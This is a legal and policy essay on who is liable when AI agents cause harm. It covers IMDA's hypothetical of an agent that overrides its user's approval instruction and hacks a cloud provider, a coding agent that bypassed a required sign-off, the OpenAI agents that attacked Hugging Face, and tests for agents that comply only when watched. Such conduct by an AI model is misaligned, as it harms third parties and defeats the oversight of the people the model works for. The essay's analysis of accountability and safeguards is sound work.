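### A class that opens at midnight

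Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) consulted more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials on this problem, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) analyses a hypothetical case.

Company Y sells a personal assistant that uses a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may do unexpected things, and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice gives the agent access to an online document that contains her phone number and card details. A cloud provider, Z, hosts the document. With every new task, Alice tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

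Alice tells her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document it needs. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that hacking was a high-impact step and that it would normally consult Alice, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

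Z could try four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What Z must prove | Whose fault matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed Z a duty of care and fell short of it, which caused a foreseeable kind of loss | The defendant's |
| Vicarious liability | A worker committed a legal wrong closely connected with the work, and the defendant was the worker's employer or something similar | The worker's |
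| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss, and the defendant is someone the law makes answerable for the agent | Nobody's |
| EU product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of damage that the law covers | Nobody's, but there must be a defect |

### Negligence

The obvious party for Z to sue is Y, which built the agent. In Singapore, Y owes Z a duty of care only if it could foresee harm to Z, the two were close enough for Y to have had Z in mind, and no policy reason weighs against a duty. Y has never dealt with Z, and the working group saw a danger of creating a duty to the whole world. But drivers owe a duty to other road users they have never met, and Y sells its agent to the general public to act on other people's systems. The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle in some countries. English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in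 negligence, whereas Singapore's courts apply the same test to every kind of loss.

Z must also show that Y was careless. According to IMDA, reasonable precautions could include testing whether the agent follows instructions and whether it tends to act illegally, and giving Alice a way to oversee it. Y seems most exposed on oversight, because Alice's only safeguard was a sentence in her prompt, which the agent read and overrode. Y could have put the approval step in separate software that made the agent wait for her answer.

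Even that might not have worked. One member of the group described a real coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without him.

The model's developer might also be at fault, for example if it knew the model ignored instructions under time pressure but didn't tell Y. Alice seems to have done all she should have. The group suggested judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and such a user would not stay up until midnight to supervise the booking of a class.

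Then Z has to prove that somebody's carelessness caused the loss. The hack could have come from the model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions or some combination. Z has neither the training data nor the logs, and the agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. Some members thought courts could handle this as they handle other complicated accidents. Others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong.

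The second group may be too pessimistic, because Z only has to show that a precaution Y should have taken would probably have prevented the hack. Z can show this without explaining the model's inner workings. Suppose an expert replays Alice's request 1,000 times and the agent breaks in 40 times, then runs the same test with a separate approval step and the agent never breaks in. That would be good evidence, though Z would need access to the same version of the model and enough records to recreate the conditions on the night of the hack.

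If Y, the developer and Alice all took reasonable care, Z loses its case and bears the cost itself.

### Is it enough to foresee some kind of harm?

Y might argue that nobody could have predicted a cyberattack from a request to book a class. The usual answer comes from the House of Lords' 1963 decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an unforeseeable explosion badly burned one of them. The Post Office was still liable, because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child. Singapore's courts follow the same principle, which requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not how it comes about.

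IMDA applies this to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company using it may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk.

Foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. Almost everything an agent does is foreseeable if the type of harm is "financial loss", but much less is if it is "loss from a break-in at a cloud provider". The paper treats the hack as arguably "an abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from the agent's everyday work. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, an executive at Singapore's government technology agency also doubts that even a generous view of foreseeability would cover the hack.

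The group finished its discussions in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that sells an agent now would find it much harder to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. OpenAI has published how often its models look for ways around barriers in office work, and a claimant could cite those figures in court.

However, foresight is only part of the claim. Car makers know that some of their cars will crash, but selling cars isn't negligent for that reason alone. Even if Y could foresee that its agent might hack somebody, Z would still lose if Y had taken enough care to prevent it.

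### Vicarious liability

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents, though it seems to suit them, because it requires a person to have committed the wrong, and the law does not treat software as a person.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that, under an influential American restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. The law firm thinks this counts against companies, since they can't argue that a tool acted outside its job, as they might with an employee. That is persuasive for contracts, where American law can bind a company to a deal its software made without human review, but less so for accidents. If the head flies off a hammer and injures someone, the owner isn't automatically liable.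 Calling the agent a tool could therefore still leave Z having to prove negligence.

A legislature could extend vicarious liability to AI agents, but it would have to decide whether Y or Alice is the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith*, a case from the 1940s, a harbour board hired out a crane with a driver, whose careless driving injured a man. The hirer told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the board liable, even though its contract described the driver as the hirer's servant. Alice is in a similar position to the hirer, because she chose the class but had much less control than Y over how the agent booked it.

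The wrong must also be closely connected with the work. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court found that the supermarket Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge. Alice's agent leaked the data while trying to do its job, so Z would have a stronger argument than the Morrisons staff did. The argument would be weaker if the agent had drifted into doing something unrelated to its job.

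### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Z would have to prove only that the agent caused Z's loss and that the law made Y answerable. Courts already impose strict liability for some dangerous things. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay although he hadn't been negligent. Some of the Singapore group found escaping water a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour. Others didn't want to class all agents as dangerous, which seems right because some only do things like sort email.

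A statute could make Y jointly liable with the model's developer and certain other companies, and require one of them to pay Z first and then recover shares from the others. Z would not have to argue about how much each company contributed to the harm, although the companies would still have to argue about it among themselves. The statute could also cap the amount owed, cover only high-risk uses, or exclude victims beyond a certain number of steps from the agent. Z is one step away, and the people whose identities thieves stole are perhaps two.

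Strict liability still gives companies a reason to test their agents, because testing can reduce the compensation they pay. The executive in The Business Times and some of the working group are therefore mostly wrong to object that it removes this reason by treating careful and careless companies alike. Suppose Y expects to pay $5 million a year in compensation, and $1 million of testing would reduce that to $2 million. Testing would save Y a net $2 million, even though Y would remain liable for every accident that still happened. Strict liability can even encourage more care than negligence, because under negligence a company that has met the standard of reasonable care has little to gain in court from going further.

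The objection is stronger when applied to users. If Y pays for everything, Alice has less reason to be careful about what she lets the agent access. The group also worried that open-ended liability could keep companies out of the market. That might be desirable if a company can't pay for the harm its agent causes, but less so if the agent does far more good than harm and most of the benefits go to people who never pay the company.

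### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

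An assistant that hacks a server to book a class seems defective by that standard. But if Alice's case happened in the EU, the directive would probably not help anyone involved. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Z. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. A leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy by themselves.

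If the agent had wiped customers' family photographs, those customers could claim compensation. To help them prove their case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

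The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. In a case about an agent's hacking, the defence would have been more plausible in 2023 than it is after the incidents of 2026. Under the directive, a contract cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

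The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so people in Z's position depend mostly on national law. In the United States, the status of software is less settled, though a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office.

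### Hacking without a hacker

Negligence doesn't require intent to harm, but crimes usually do. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Neither Alice nor Y intended to access Z's servers. The agent took deliberate-looking steps to get in, and a human assistant who did the same could go to prison, but the law doesn't recognise software as having intentions of its own.

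Singapore's courts faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), when trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a glitch. To cancel the trades, the losing side had to show that the other side knew of the mistake, but computers had made the trades without human involvement. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error.

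The majority's approach made sense for software that always follows its programmer's rules. If a court applied it to Alice's agent, it would nearly always find that nobody had the relevant knowledge, because the agent's programmers never considered that it might book a class by hacking Z.

Ayres and Balkin take a position closer to the dissent in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by giving a job to a machine that has none. The law should therefore either attribute intentions to the machine based on its conduct, or judge that conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Responsibility still falls on the people and companies that design and use the AI, and they should not owe less care because they replaced a human with software.

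This approach works well for compensation. A reasonable assistant would have waited for Z's service to come back, so the agent's conduct fell short, regardless of its internal state. But Z still wouldn't know whether to sue Y, the developer or Alice. The approach is also a poor basis for sending anyone to prison, since a criminal conviction normally depends on what the person knew or wanted.

The law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford researcher John Nay keep the idea of intent but treat it as a practical legal tool. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Mondaq summarises five factors they propose for deciding when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how far the system went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust,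 how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where people use it.

The first two factors clearly apply to Alice's agent, which went far beyond its instructions and treated Z's outage as an obstacle. The third depends on how Y marketed the agent. The agent's written reasoning, if reliable, makes its conduct easier to explain. On the last factor, the agent had a consumer's card details but was only booking a class. The factors therefore lean towards treating the hack as intentional, but they help much less in deciding whose intention it was. The two authors would attribute it to people or companies, potentially including users, but it would be strange to call Alice a deliberate hacker when she had told the agent to ask first.

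### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block offending companies.

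Large developers measure how well their models can hack, so they could hardly claim not to know about this ability. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence claim. This would be a major change to the CFAA, which currently bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. It would also allow prosecutors to seek prison sentences for what may be only carelessness. At the Washington discussion that Keith reported, participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

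The bill's effect on users is less clear. MeriTalk describes liability for operators who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes" damage. Read literally, this could cover Alice, who knowingly ran the agent, and a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes a narrower test, under which the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. Hawley had earlier described liability for users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Alice would not be liable under either of the last two versions.

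The bill was still a proposal in early November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American appeals court has begun to decide who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and sued in November 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent that favors Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook shut out a company whose users had willingly shared their passwords. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

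On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit vacated it. The court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because it is "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over potentially destructive agents. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case goes back to the lower court.

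The decision is narrow because it concerns only a preliminary injunction, so Amazon could still win at trial, and because it depends on how Comet works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the court as finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The customers also wanted the assistant to do what it did.

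If a court applied the same reasoning to the midnight hack, Alice would be the one who accessed Z's servers. She didn't do so intentionally, so she would not have broken the CFAA. Neither would Y, because it would not have accessed the servers at all. The agent could therefore break into a computer without anybody committing the offence, which is roughly the gap that Hawley and Murphy want to close. A court could avoid this result by limiting the ruling to agents that do what their users asked.

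OpenAI was running the agents itself in the Hugging Face case, so it could not point to a separate user. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued the company under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit, and intent is likely to be a problem for the computer-access claim.

### Can a company blame the AI?

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. When he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it had told him. In 2024 the tribunal called this argument "remarkable", rejected it, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

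California has since rejected a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as Mondaq points out, the law doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still use evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

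In California, Y could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the hack. Courts may have trouble separating the first argument from the other two because they are similar in practice. The statute mainly keeps attention on what Y did.

Poultney (2026) reported on 2 November that four leading British regulators have said organisations deploying autonomous agents remain responsible for how they use them and for complying with existing law. An organisation therefore can't blame the agent when it answers to a regulator. The regulators' statement doesn't settle who must compensate whom, and it is aimed at organisations rather than consumers like Alice. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) argued in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain's legal framework for AI agents needed updating.

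### Moving the bill to the customer

Companies that cannot blame the agent can still try to shift liability to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Y's terms place much the same responsibility on Alice.

Indemnity terms normally bind only the parties to the contract, so they can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer. But they can affect who pays in the end. Suppose a bakery uses an agent to order flour and has promised the developer that it will cover any resulting claims. The agent hacks a supplier, and the supplier wins damages from the developer. The developer can then recover the money from the bakery, which has no way to retrain the model. The developer may have to pay if the bakery goes bankrupt, but otherwise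 it has little reason to fix the problem.

The Singapore group feared that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, consumers will bear the risk. Laws against unfair contract terms, which Singapore and some other places have, may prevent this. The group also saw sensible uses for contracts. For example, if a company's agents buy goods and staff review the purchases once a week, the company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week.

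### Can lawsuits do the work of advance regulation?

Hawley predicts, very plausibly, that developers who know they will be liable will "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. Liability also has some advantages over rules that apply before a product goes on sale. Nobody has to write down the agent's intended purpose or list everything it might do. The developer, which knows far more about its agent than a regulator does, can look for the cheapest way to prevent harm. A claim for damages can also cover harm that an agent causes during training, before there is any product to approve.

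Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm when the possible damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 million in assets, and its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25,000, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

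Compulsory insurance could correct this by making somebody cover more of the loss. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent and charge less for good safeguards. However, insurers set prices from past claims, and new models arrive every few months. Participants in the Washington panel also noted that different companies' systems may share weaknesses. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year, the insurer would pay about $10 million a year on average and seldom more than $12 million. If they all use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer would owe $1 billion.

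The panel discussed a liability scheme from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each American reactor's operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators pay into a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, while the nuclear pool is spread across more than 90 reactors, so an AI pool would need much larger contributions from each company or a lower limit.

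Victims also have to know whom to sue. In May 2026, somebody uploaded hundreds of packages to the software registry RubyGems in an attack. Outside researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, and OpenAI said it was investigating. An agent that left fewer clues might never be traced to its owner. Services Australia did not hear from OpenAI about the Medicare breach until nearly three months after it happened.

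Even a victim who knows whom to sue may not bother if the loss is small. If the hack in Singapore cost 2,000 people $300 each, they would lose $600,000 in total, but none of them would hire an expert in language models to recover $300. IMDA's group suggested cheaper ways of settling disputes, duties to keep records, and presumptions that help claimants. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). That would help claimants too, but somebody would have to require the disclosures before the accident.

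Compensation can replace stolen money, but it can't make leaked medical records private again or bring back a patient who died because an agent shut down a hospital's computers. To prevent harms like these, a court has to act beforehand. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an order that would bar the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. A judge who granted it would be setting the terms on which a company may build AI, but would have no technical staff and only the evidence from one case.

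## What would regulation designed for agents require?

A regulator can set conditions on an agent before it hurts somebody, whereas a court usually learns about it afterwards. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed requiring companies to confine their agents, make them less persistent and independent, or train them to obey the law. They have also proposed that companies manage risk in a more disciplined way while officials monitor the agents at work. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a good test of these ideas because it began with an ordinary research task.

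### Confining agents to small spaces

Ordinary risk assessment works best on an agent that can do only a few things. Faroldi accepts it for agents in closed settings, such as a medical triage assistant that follows a fixed protocol or a coding agent that can't reach anything outside its test environment. A regulator could require providers to confine an agent to a setting narrow enough to assess before they sell it.

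Two tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. One said that an agent should never use a confidential sales database together with Google Search, unless the company has approved Google to receive the data. If the complaints agent has four tools (the order database, the payment system, email and a calendar), an assessor can check each tool, then the six pairs and the four groups of three. If it has 12 tools, there are 66 pairs and 220 groups of three.

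Such a limit has to hold even if the agent tries to ignore it. The IBM developers typically wrote their rules into the agent's prompt, and eight of them worried that the agent would break these rules. One said such rules were "not really constraints". Reed and colleagues draw the same lesson from data protection law. They think a firm must use technical means to stop an agent from going beyond what the firm expects, and that a policy for reviewing the agent's decisions isn't enough.

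Many developers already confine their agents. Of the 35 developers interviewed, eight limited which tools their agents could use or how they could use them, and 15 fixed some of the agent's actions or responses in advance. One team had replaced its adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems in August, after an unreleased model had reached external systems. These measures suggest that people who build agents think confinement works, but the interviews don't measure how much harm it prevents. Developers can also be wrong about whether a system is confined, as OpenAI was when it believed its July hacking exercise was isolated.

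Restricting the agent to downloading files from a list of official statistics pages would probably have prevented the Medicare breach. But then it couldn't have looked for unlisted sources, which is a large part of research. The main objection to confinement is that it removes much of what customers are paying for. Twelve of the IBM developers described a trade-off between safeguards and performance, and one said the agent became less valuable the more the team limited its tools.

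Many jobs are narrow enough that limiting what an agent can do has little downside. A bank, for example, loses little if its complaints agent can't browse the web. Limits are a bigger drawback in open-ended work. A company that limits its research agent may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is a good reason to make the limits compulsory for both. Their customers would still end up with worse research agents.

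### Capping agency itself

A regulator could limit how much an agent acts by itself, instead of what it can reach. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people rises as they hand over more control. They opposed developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people have set. The paper came out about a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

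In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that testing couldn't show whether a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods was safe. The agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and if it didn't, the test itself could be dangerous. They therefore proposed that governments should forbid developers to build such agents and should control the resources needed to build them.

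Models often recognise when they are being tested, so Cohen and colleagues have a better case now than in 2024. But both proposals depend on a boundary that is hard to define. Coding agents write and run their own code every day, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a given product does so within human limits. A ban on planning agents above a certain ability level also requires someone to determine that ability, ideally before anyone builds the agent.

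*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes replacing the line with a measurement of agency. It treats agency as separate from intelligence and divides it into three dimensions.

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. A rigid complaints agent might offer refunds even when customers would rather have a replacement.
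- Independent operation is how far a system proceeds without human help. If a customer has two orders and mentions "my parcel", an independent agent works out which one she probably means, while a less independent agent asks.
- Goal persistence is how far a system keeps pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. If the payment system rejects a refund, a persistent agent looks for another way to pay it.

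To measure these, Boddy and Joseph would look inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers can collect these numbers while the model is behaving persistently and while it is giving up, then find a direction that separates the two. A simple program called a linear probe reads how far the model lies along that direction at any moment. A second step pushes the model along the direction to change its behaviour:

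$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d v_{d,\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$, $v_{d,\ell}$ is the direction for dimension $d$ of agency, and $\alpha_d$ is the strength of the push. The operator chooses a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts the push until the probe's reading matches it. A push of 1 moves the probe's raw score by one standard deviation on a standard set of tasks. This scaling is meant to give a setting the same meaning on different models.

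Regulators could require a test before release, set a lower limit on readings for hospitals than for marketing departments, or forbid any agent with readings above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings. For an agent in critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it keeps working reliably and still does what people tell it.

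There is some evidence for the technique, but none yet for applying it to agency. Yida Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that probes could find and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments on agency and say their approach still needs testing.

Even accurate readings might not predict harm. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts this with crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers can expect it to withstand a slower one, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a similar theory of language models, so an agent with a low reading in a test may have a high one at work. Boddy and Joseph's controller would partly address this, because it would keep running while the agent was in use. They also argue that an agent can disguise what it writes more easily than its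 internal numbers. That would help if the direction found in the laboratory still corresponded to persistence elsewhere, which an experiment would have to show.

A cap on goal persistence could also have mixed effects. An agent with little persistence is more likely to stop when a website refuses it. But it may also be more likely to drift, for example by abandoning the complaints to reorganise the customer database. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have wanted an agent that kept to its subject but gave up on a source that had refused it. A single control for persistence might not produce both behaviours.

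Researchers could test whether a cap is worth having with a fairly simple experiment. They could give an agent the same 1,000 office tasks at several settings and count how often it finished the task and how often it tried to get around a barrier. Suppose a lower setting cut the attempts from 600 to 100 and completed tasks from 900 to 850. A cap at that setting would prevent most of these attempts and only slightly reduce the work the agent completed. If completed tasks fell to 200 instead of 850, the cap would mostly limit the agent's usefulness.

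### Making agents obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that refuse to do anything illegal, even if their users order them to. Most human assistants show the same restraint. They could use a computer to commit fraud but don't, even when it would help their employer.

Their argument draws on agency law, which governs people who act for others. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and assesses their proposal, agency law developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. If a manager tells a clerk to forge an invoice, the clerk can refuse, and a court can punish her if she doesn't. A manager with a fully obedient AI agent can get the invoice forged without persuading anyone.

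The same danger is greater in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before officials give agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law. A minister who wanted to open thousands of private letters illegally would currently need many people's help, and some of them might resign or call a journalist.

Faroldi starts from the failure of product rules and reaches a similar proposal. The law regulates people by telling them what they must and mustn't do and holding them to account afterwards, rather than by stating what they are for and listing how they might be misused. He thinks this is possible because people respond to reasons, because their conduct is too unpredictable for physical restraints alone, and because an observer can't reliably tell whether someone accepts a rule or merely complies with it. In his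 view, sufficiently general AI agents would share all three traits.

The claim about responding to reasons is the doubtful one, because Faroldi says it holds only if developers design the agent properly. He wants agents to treat a legal rule as a reason in itself rather than as a cost. For example, suppose breaking a rule would save an agent's user €5 but carries a 1 per cent chance of a €100 fine. The expected fine is only €1, so an agent that treats the rule as a cost will break it. An agent that treats the rule as a reason won't do the calculation. Faroldi admits this is technically demanding, because when developers reward the agent, they would have to keep information about what is right separate from information about what works.

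The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks on outside software in one of OpenAI's tests, so agents can respond to an explicit prohibition. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack wasn't part of the task, so more legal knowledge would have done little to stop them.

Law written for people may also fit agents badly. Kolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Large numbers of agents might also learn to get around rules designed to stop humans from manipulating financial markets. Other laws depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. Sometimes the law itself is unclear. Two courts disagreed about Amazon's claim against Perplexity, so an agent told to obey the law would have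 had to guess what it required.

Supporters can reply that much of the law is clear enough to start with. An agent doesn't need a theory of intent to avoid breaking into computers, stealing money or forging documents, and it can ask a person about doubtful cases. Avoiding these acts would cover most of the serious conduct in the 2026 incidents. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step that leaves many questions open.

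### Telling compliance from its appearance

Faroldi treats acceptance as hard to observe in both agents and people. This makes the comparison with human law more natural, but it also makes his proposal hard to enforce. A regulator could require agents to obey the law but have no good way to tell whether a particular agent would obey it when nobody was looking.

One approach is to test the agent both with and without apparent monitoring. A tester could give it 1,000 tasks in which breaking a rule would help, with monitoring visibly on, and another 1,000 with monitoring apparently off. If it breaks the rule twice in the first set and 40 times in the second, it is responding to the monitoring. Two violations in each set would be encouraging, but the agent may have detected that both sets were tests.

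A tester could also raise the reward for breaking the rule little by little. An agent that starts to cheat once the gain exceeds the likely penalty is weighing the two against each other instead of treating the rule as binding. To find out whether an agent follows the spirit of a rule, the tester could invent one that can't have been in its training data, such as a ban on emailing or phoning customers on Sundays so that staff leave them in peace. An agent that sends text messages instead has followed the letter of the rule but not its purpose.

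Probes like those of Boddy and Joseph might add evidence from inside the model. If a model's internal numbers look the same when it refuses to commit a crime in a test and in real use, it is less likely to be behaving well only because it is being tested. Nobody has shown that this method works for checking whether a model obeys the law.

Together, these tests could expose an agent that only pretends to comply, but they couldn't prove that an agent was sincere. For many jobs this doesn't matter. A shop doesn't need to know why its complaints agent follows consumer law as long as it keeps doing so, which the shop can check by sampling refunds. Sincerity matters most where checking is hardest and a single violation could be very serious, such as in a police force or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. An agent in a job like that should have tight permissions even if it passes every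 test. This is consistent with Faroldi's view that confinement and legal norms are complementary.

### Regulating how companies manage risk

Regulators can avoid some of these questions about the agent by regulating the company. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), law professor Cary Coglianese and computer scientist Colton Crum compare fixed rules to the barriers on a mountain road, which work because the road doesn't move. AI systems vary too much and change too fast for a regulator to know where to put the barriers. Coglianese and Crum compare regulating the company to requiring a dog's owner to use a leash, which lets the dog explore while the owner keeps hold of it.

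A regulator might ban the use of race in hiring software. The software could still discriminate by postcode, which often correlates with race, and the ban might stop the developer from checking for this. A management-based rule would instead require the developer to check its software for discrimination, correct any it finds, and keep checking. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) defines this approach as requiring or encouraging firms to evaluate the risks of their business and plan how to manage them, and puts almost all Western AI regulation so far in this category.

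Coglianese and Crum would keep some fixed tests. A car's AI braking system would still have to pass the ordinary test for brakes, because brakes have a clear purpose. They propose the leash mainly for systems with many uses.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates both the need for a leash and its weakness. A self-driving car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her but failed to identify her. The car's human safety driver, who was there to intervene in such situations, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

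Singapore has applied management-based regulation specifically to agents. Its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, recommends that companies choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's powers before they start. They should also decide who is accountable for the agent and which actions need human approval, test and monitor it throughout its lifecycle, and tell users what it can do. Much of this is confinement, but the company decides how strict it should be.

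Large developers have similar systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a single process for meeting the Californian and EU rules on advanced models. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally that might evade oversight.

### What companies notice and rank first

Management-based regulation depends on companies looking for the right risks. Lee and colleagues asked each IBM developer to rank five risks the developer had already marked as relevant, and to explain the ranking. Fourteen developers prioritized risks that would make the agent do its job badly. Thirteen mentioned whether people would use the product, 12 failures after release, and 11 legal or regulatory trouble. Developers paid much less attention to wider harms, such as lost jobs.

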